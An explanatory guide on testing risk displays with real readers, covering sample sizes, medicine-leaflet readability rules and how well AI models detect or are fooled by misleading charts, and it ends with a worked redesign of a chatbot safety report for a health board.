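The questions test whether readers get the values right, draw the right conclusion and have the right amount of confidence in it. The fourth question can't be answered from the page, so it identifies readers who assume that a good result covers everything. The designer should set the pass mark before the test, because it is easy to decide afterwards that 65% is good enough.

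The designer then drafts two or three formats that differ in an important way, such as whether they show failures or successes. One should be a short text or a table, because Abukmail and colleagues found that graphs did little better than text.

People similar to the intended readers then test the drafts. Each person sees one draft, answers the questions with the page in view and says what they would decide. Asking them to explain their answers shows the designer what to fix. The people who wrote the report can't stand in for these readers, because they already know what the page means.

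After revising the page, the designer tests it on new readers, because the first group has learned the answers. The final page should include the test result, the number and type of readers tested, and the questions they found hardest.

### Why preference is not enough

Asking readers which draft they like is quicker, but they may prefer the wrong one, as the physicians in Elting and colleagues' study did.

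Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, randomly assigned 407 members of the US public to see one of the two displays. Both showed the risks of stroke and death five years after three treatments for a blocked neck artery. To pass, readers had to answer all three questions correctly, a rule the researchers set in advance. The pass rate was 61% with the icon array and 59% with the bar graph. Participants then saw both displays, and 66% preferred the bar graph. Of those, 88% said it was easier to read and understand.

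Readers' skills mattered far more than the format. Of the people with perfect scores on a short test of numbers and graphs, 77% passed, compared with 42% of everyone else. A designer who tests a page only on confident graph readers will overestimate how well other people understand it.

Preference was a better but still unreliable guide in a Norwegian trial. In *The Effect of Alternative Graphical Displays*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) asked 1,760 people whether they would see a doctor to get antibiotics for a sore throat. Some graphs showed that 46% of patients still had symptoms on day 3 with antibiotics and 66% without. Another showed that symptoms lasted 63 hours with antibiotics and 79 without.

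| Display | Would see a doctor | Share of all participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Bar graph of how long symptoms last | 20% | 38% |
| Bar graph of symptoms on day 3 | 34% | 30% |
| Bar graph of symptoms on days 3 and 7 | 27% | 17% |
| Happy and sad faces, day 3 | 35% | 14% |
| No information | 23% | – |

Everyone later saw all four displays and fuller information, then decided again. This time 22% said they would see a doctor, and the researchers used that figure as a benchmark for an informed choice. The graph of duration, which was the most popular, gave the result closest to the benchmark. But the result for the second most popular display was much further from it than the result for the less popular graph of days 3 and 7. If the designer had not drafted the graph of duration, a vote would have chosen a display that led many more people to decide to see a doctor.

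People who saw no information came closest to the benchmark. A test can include a no-information group to check whether a display is better than nothing. Readers' preferences are still worth recording, because people may not read a display they dislike.

### How Europe tests medicine leaflets

Medicine leaflets pose a similar problem, because a company with a commercial interest writes them about a technical subject for non-experts. Since 2005, EU law has required drug companies to make sure their leaflets are legible, clear and easy to use by consulting target patient groups, and to give regulators the results.

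The European Commission's readability guideline describes a suitable test. After a small pilot, interviewers ask 20 people, in two rounds of ten, about the leaflet's most important points. The company can revise the leaflet between rounds. For the leaflet to pass, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. This means that 81% of participants, or about 16 of the 20, must do both.

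With so few readers, luck affects the result. If 70% of all patients would answer a question correctly, at least 16 out of 20 will do so about 24% of the time. If 90% would, the question will pass about 96% of the time. Even if 90% of patients would answer each question correctly, a leaflet has only about an even chance of passing all of 15 independent questions. The test is therefore better at finding passages that need rewriting than at measuring exactly how many patients understand them.

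A test of an AI report would need harder questions, because a board member has to weigh conflicting results, while a patient mostly has to find an instruction and follow it. A board member could find every number on the page and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### How many readers a test needs

If 18 of 20 readers answer a question correctly, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. That is enough to show that most readers understand the point, but not that 90% do.

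Comparing two formats takes more people. Suppose the shares of readers who answer correctly are p₁ with one format and p₂ with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of readers needed for each format is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a rise from 60% to 75%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 readers per format.

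| Rise in correct answers | Readers needed per format |
|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% to 70% | about 350 |
| 60% to 75% | about 150 |
| 60% to 90% | about 30 |

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Scalia and colleagues concluded that they needed 394 participants in total to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but the standard calculation gives 394 in each group. Their trial was therefore about half the size it should have been. Its result is consistent with the icons being anywhere from 7 points worse than the bars to 12 points better, so it doesn't show that the two formats work equally well.

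Most producers don't need a trial this large. Several rounds of testing with ten readers each will reveal the worst faults, and if two drafts both pass, choosing the slightly worse one does little harm. A large comparison makes more sense for a template that will be used in hundreds of reports.

### When only a dozen officials can take part

A regulator may have only a few suitable readers, but twelve are enough to find common misreadings. If a page misleads 20% of officials, the chance that at least one of the twelve will make the mistake is 93% (1 − 0.8¹²). For a mistake that 10% would make, the chance is 72%. Testing six readers, revising the page, and then testing the other six would make better use of the same people, because the second group can check whether the revision worked.

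A test with twelve readers is too small to show that a page works well. Even if all twelve answer correctly, the share of all intended readers who would do so could be as low as about 76%.

Each official can also try both formats in random order, with different data in each so that the first answers don't give away the second. Suppose eight officials answer correctly only with the new format, one only with the old, and three do equally well with both. If the formats were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With only twelve officials, the test would probably miss a smaller improvement.

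To detect smaller differences, the regulator can run the large comparison on members of the public and keep the officials for a final check. Toma and Bell's aids, for example, improved officials' judgements about as much as the public's. But a test on the public can't show what officials read into a phrase because of their legal duties or years of experience. Retired officials and staff from similar agencies can help with that, and testing them avoids teaching the board the answers before it sees the real report.

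### Fixes aimed at the reader

An overseer who can't control the display can try to learn to read it better. Short training works best when it teaches a method. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer published a computer tutorial, lasting under two hours, that taught people to turn probabilities into natural frequencies. People who took it retained the skill better than people who had learned to put the numbers into Bayes' rule. Learning to recognise a misleading chart seems to help less, since truncated axes still misled people who had been taught about them.

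A warning such as "This axis starts at 90%" takes almost no effort to add, but the reader still has to imagine the bars at their proper heights, so a redrawn chart helps more.

A standing checklist helps a committee ask every supplier the same questions, such as where the axis starts, what the percentages are shares of and which results are missing. Evidence from surgery is mixed. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths and complications fell after eight hospitals introduced a checklist, but in 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after hospitals across Ontario introduced them. A committee can tick boxes without looking at the display, so each item should require a written answer, such as "the axis starts at 90".

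An expert intermediary can ask for the data and rerun the analysis, which a checklist can't do. Experts who only look at the chart are no safeguard, because they also misread truncated axes and error bars. The intermediary's summary is also a display that can mislead, so it needs testing too. Checklists, training and intermediaries can add to a good display but don't replace it, because each new board member has to be trained again, while a clear display helps everyone who reads it.

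### Can AI tools catch misleading charts?

An AI tool could check every chart in a 200-page report within minutes. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) tested AI chart checking in *Is this chart lying to me?* using Misviz, a benchmark of 2,604 real charts, about 70% of them misleading. The misleading charts contain 12 kinds of flaw, including truncated axes, 3D effects and bars that don't match their labels.

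OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether a chart was misleading 84% of the time, though calling every chart misleading would score about 70%. OpenAI's o3 was the best model at naming the exact flaws, and it got them right in 59% of the misleading charts.

GPT-4.1 caught 94% of the misleading charts, but its published scores imply that it also flagged nearly 40% of the sound ones. If one chart in ten that a regulator receives is misleading, about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

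A simple rule-based program did better when it had exact data about the axes. On computer-generated charts, where it had this data, 99.7% of the charts it flagged were misleading, though it missed 28% of the misleading ones. On real charts, it had to read the axes from the image, and it identified the exact flaws in only 3% of the misleading ones. A regulator that wants automatic checks should therefore ask developers for the data behind each chart as well as the picture.

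Misleading charts can also fool models. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, asked 18 models questions about such charts. The models averaged 25.6%, the same as guessing. In two earlier tests, people's accuracy fell from 80% with non-misleading charts to 39% with misleading ones, and from 89% to 49%. In Chen, Song and colleagues' *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025), 24 models answered questions from a set of 3,026 about misleading charts. Most scored around 40%, and the best scored 50%.

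Models released since then read ordinary charts much better. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, found that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash outperformed the general public overall. But the models were inconsistent at naming flaws and often reported ones that weren't there. On 285 corrected charts, Claude reported 250 false flaws, GPT 418 and Gemini 625. Some of these may be matters of taste, since the most common complaint was that a chart was too small.

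Newer models read charts well but still act on misleading ones. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that involved reading a dashboard and choosing an action on a form. The models succeeded 77% of the time with honest charts and 43% with misleading ones, with everything else unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85% to 54%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84% to 51%. In 89% of the cases where a misleading chart made a model fail a task it could otherwise do, the model chose the action the chart wrongly suggested. An official who asks an AI assistant to summarise a report's misleading charts could therefore receive the same false message in confident prose.

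A general warning helped models only slightly, raising success with misleading charts from 41% to 46% in a test of six models. Extracting the numbers from the chart worked better. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues had three models extract a table from each chart and gave only the table to a text model. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15 to 20 points, but extraction errors lowered accuracy on honest charts by up to 8.5 points. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, used a similar first step and found a 76% reduction in their measure of how far misleading charts shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers.

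So an AI tool is probably most useful for redrawing a chart from the developer's data, with the axis starting at zero, so that a person can compare the two versions. The tool won't find problems that appear in neither the chart nor the data, such as the 23 tasks missing from OpenAI's coding scores. Charts can also mislead through selective data or false claims about causes. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) included such cases among 2,336 tweets about COVID-19. The 16 models tested had a basic ability to spot misleading elements, but this ability depended on how the researchers worded the request.

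Producers who use AI to draw charts also need a separate check. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no chart-making experience work with ChatGPT. Of the 178 charts it produced, 50 had truncated axes and 42 were unusable or nearly so. ChatGPT didn't identify any of those 42 as a problem, and participants tried to verify ChatGPT's data only three times. Two participants got opposite trends from the same film data because one chart showed yearly averages and the other yearly totals. Lee and colleagues recommend checking each chart against explicit criteria in a review step separate from drawing.

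AI models cannot replace human test readers, because different charts mislead models and people. When charts showed values as areas, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly and models 5.6%. When charts had two vertical axes, people answered 16% correctly and models 35%. A designer who tested drafts only on models might therefore remove a bubble chart that people read well and keep a double axis that misleads them.

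### A redesign, before and after

The chatbot's developer sends the board a page titled "Version 2 raises the bar on safety". The page shows two bars labelled "correct responses", 92% for the current version and 95% for version 2. The axis starts at 90%, so the second bar is two and a half times as tall as the first.

The test results behind the chart are less reassuring.

| Type of message | Current version's errors | Version 2's errors |
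|---|---|---|
| Emergencies (400) | 12 (3%) | 28 (7%) |
| Other messages (1,600) | 148 (9.25%) | 72 (4.5%) |
| All (2,000) | 160 (8%) | 100 (5%) |

Starting the axis at zero would make the bars honest but still hide the rise in missed emergencies. The designer therefore replaces the chart with a table of what the board could expect in its own service, which receives 10,000 messages a week, including about 100 emergencies. The new page reads:

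> Version 2 makes fewer mistakes overall but misses more emergencies. The board can replace the current version, keep it or ask for changes first.

| In an average week | Current version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 100 | 3 | 7 |
| Other messages answered wrongly, out of 9,900 | about 920 | about 450 |

> Version 2 would miss about 4 more emergencies a week on average (95% interval: 1 to 7 more). All test messages were in English, so we do not know how well either version handles other languages. We tested this page on 20 lay members of other health boards, and 18 correctly identified which version misses more emergencies.

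An earlier draft gave the emergency results as "3% missed" and "7% missed". In the first round of testing, six of ten readers thought these were shares of all messages, which would have meant 700 missed emergencies a week with version 2. The designer switched to weekly counts, then tested the page on 20 new readers.

Some choices on the new page could still influence the board. Its title mentions the improvement first, and its table lists emergencies at the top. The table also groups all other errors together, although a wrong dose is much worse than a wrong address. If some of the 450 errors could injure someone, they need their own row.

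Whichever display it uses, the board has to judge for itself whether 470 fewer wrong answers are worth four more missed emergencies. But once it can see both numbers, it can ask whether the developer could keep the current version's emergency detection and use version 2 for everything else.
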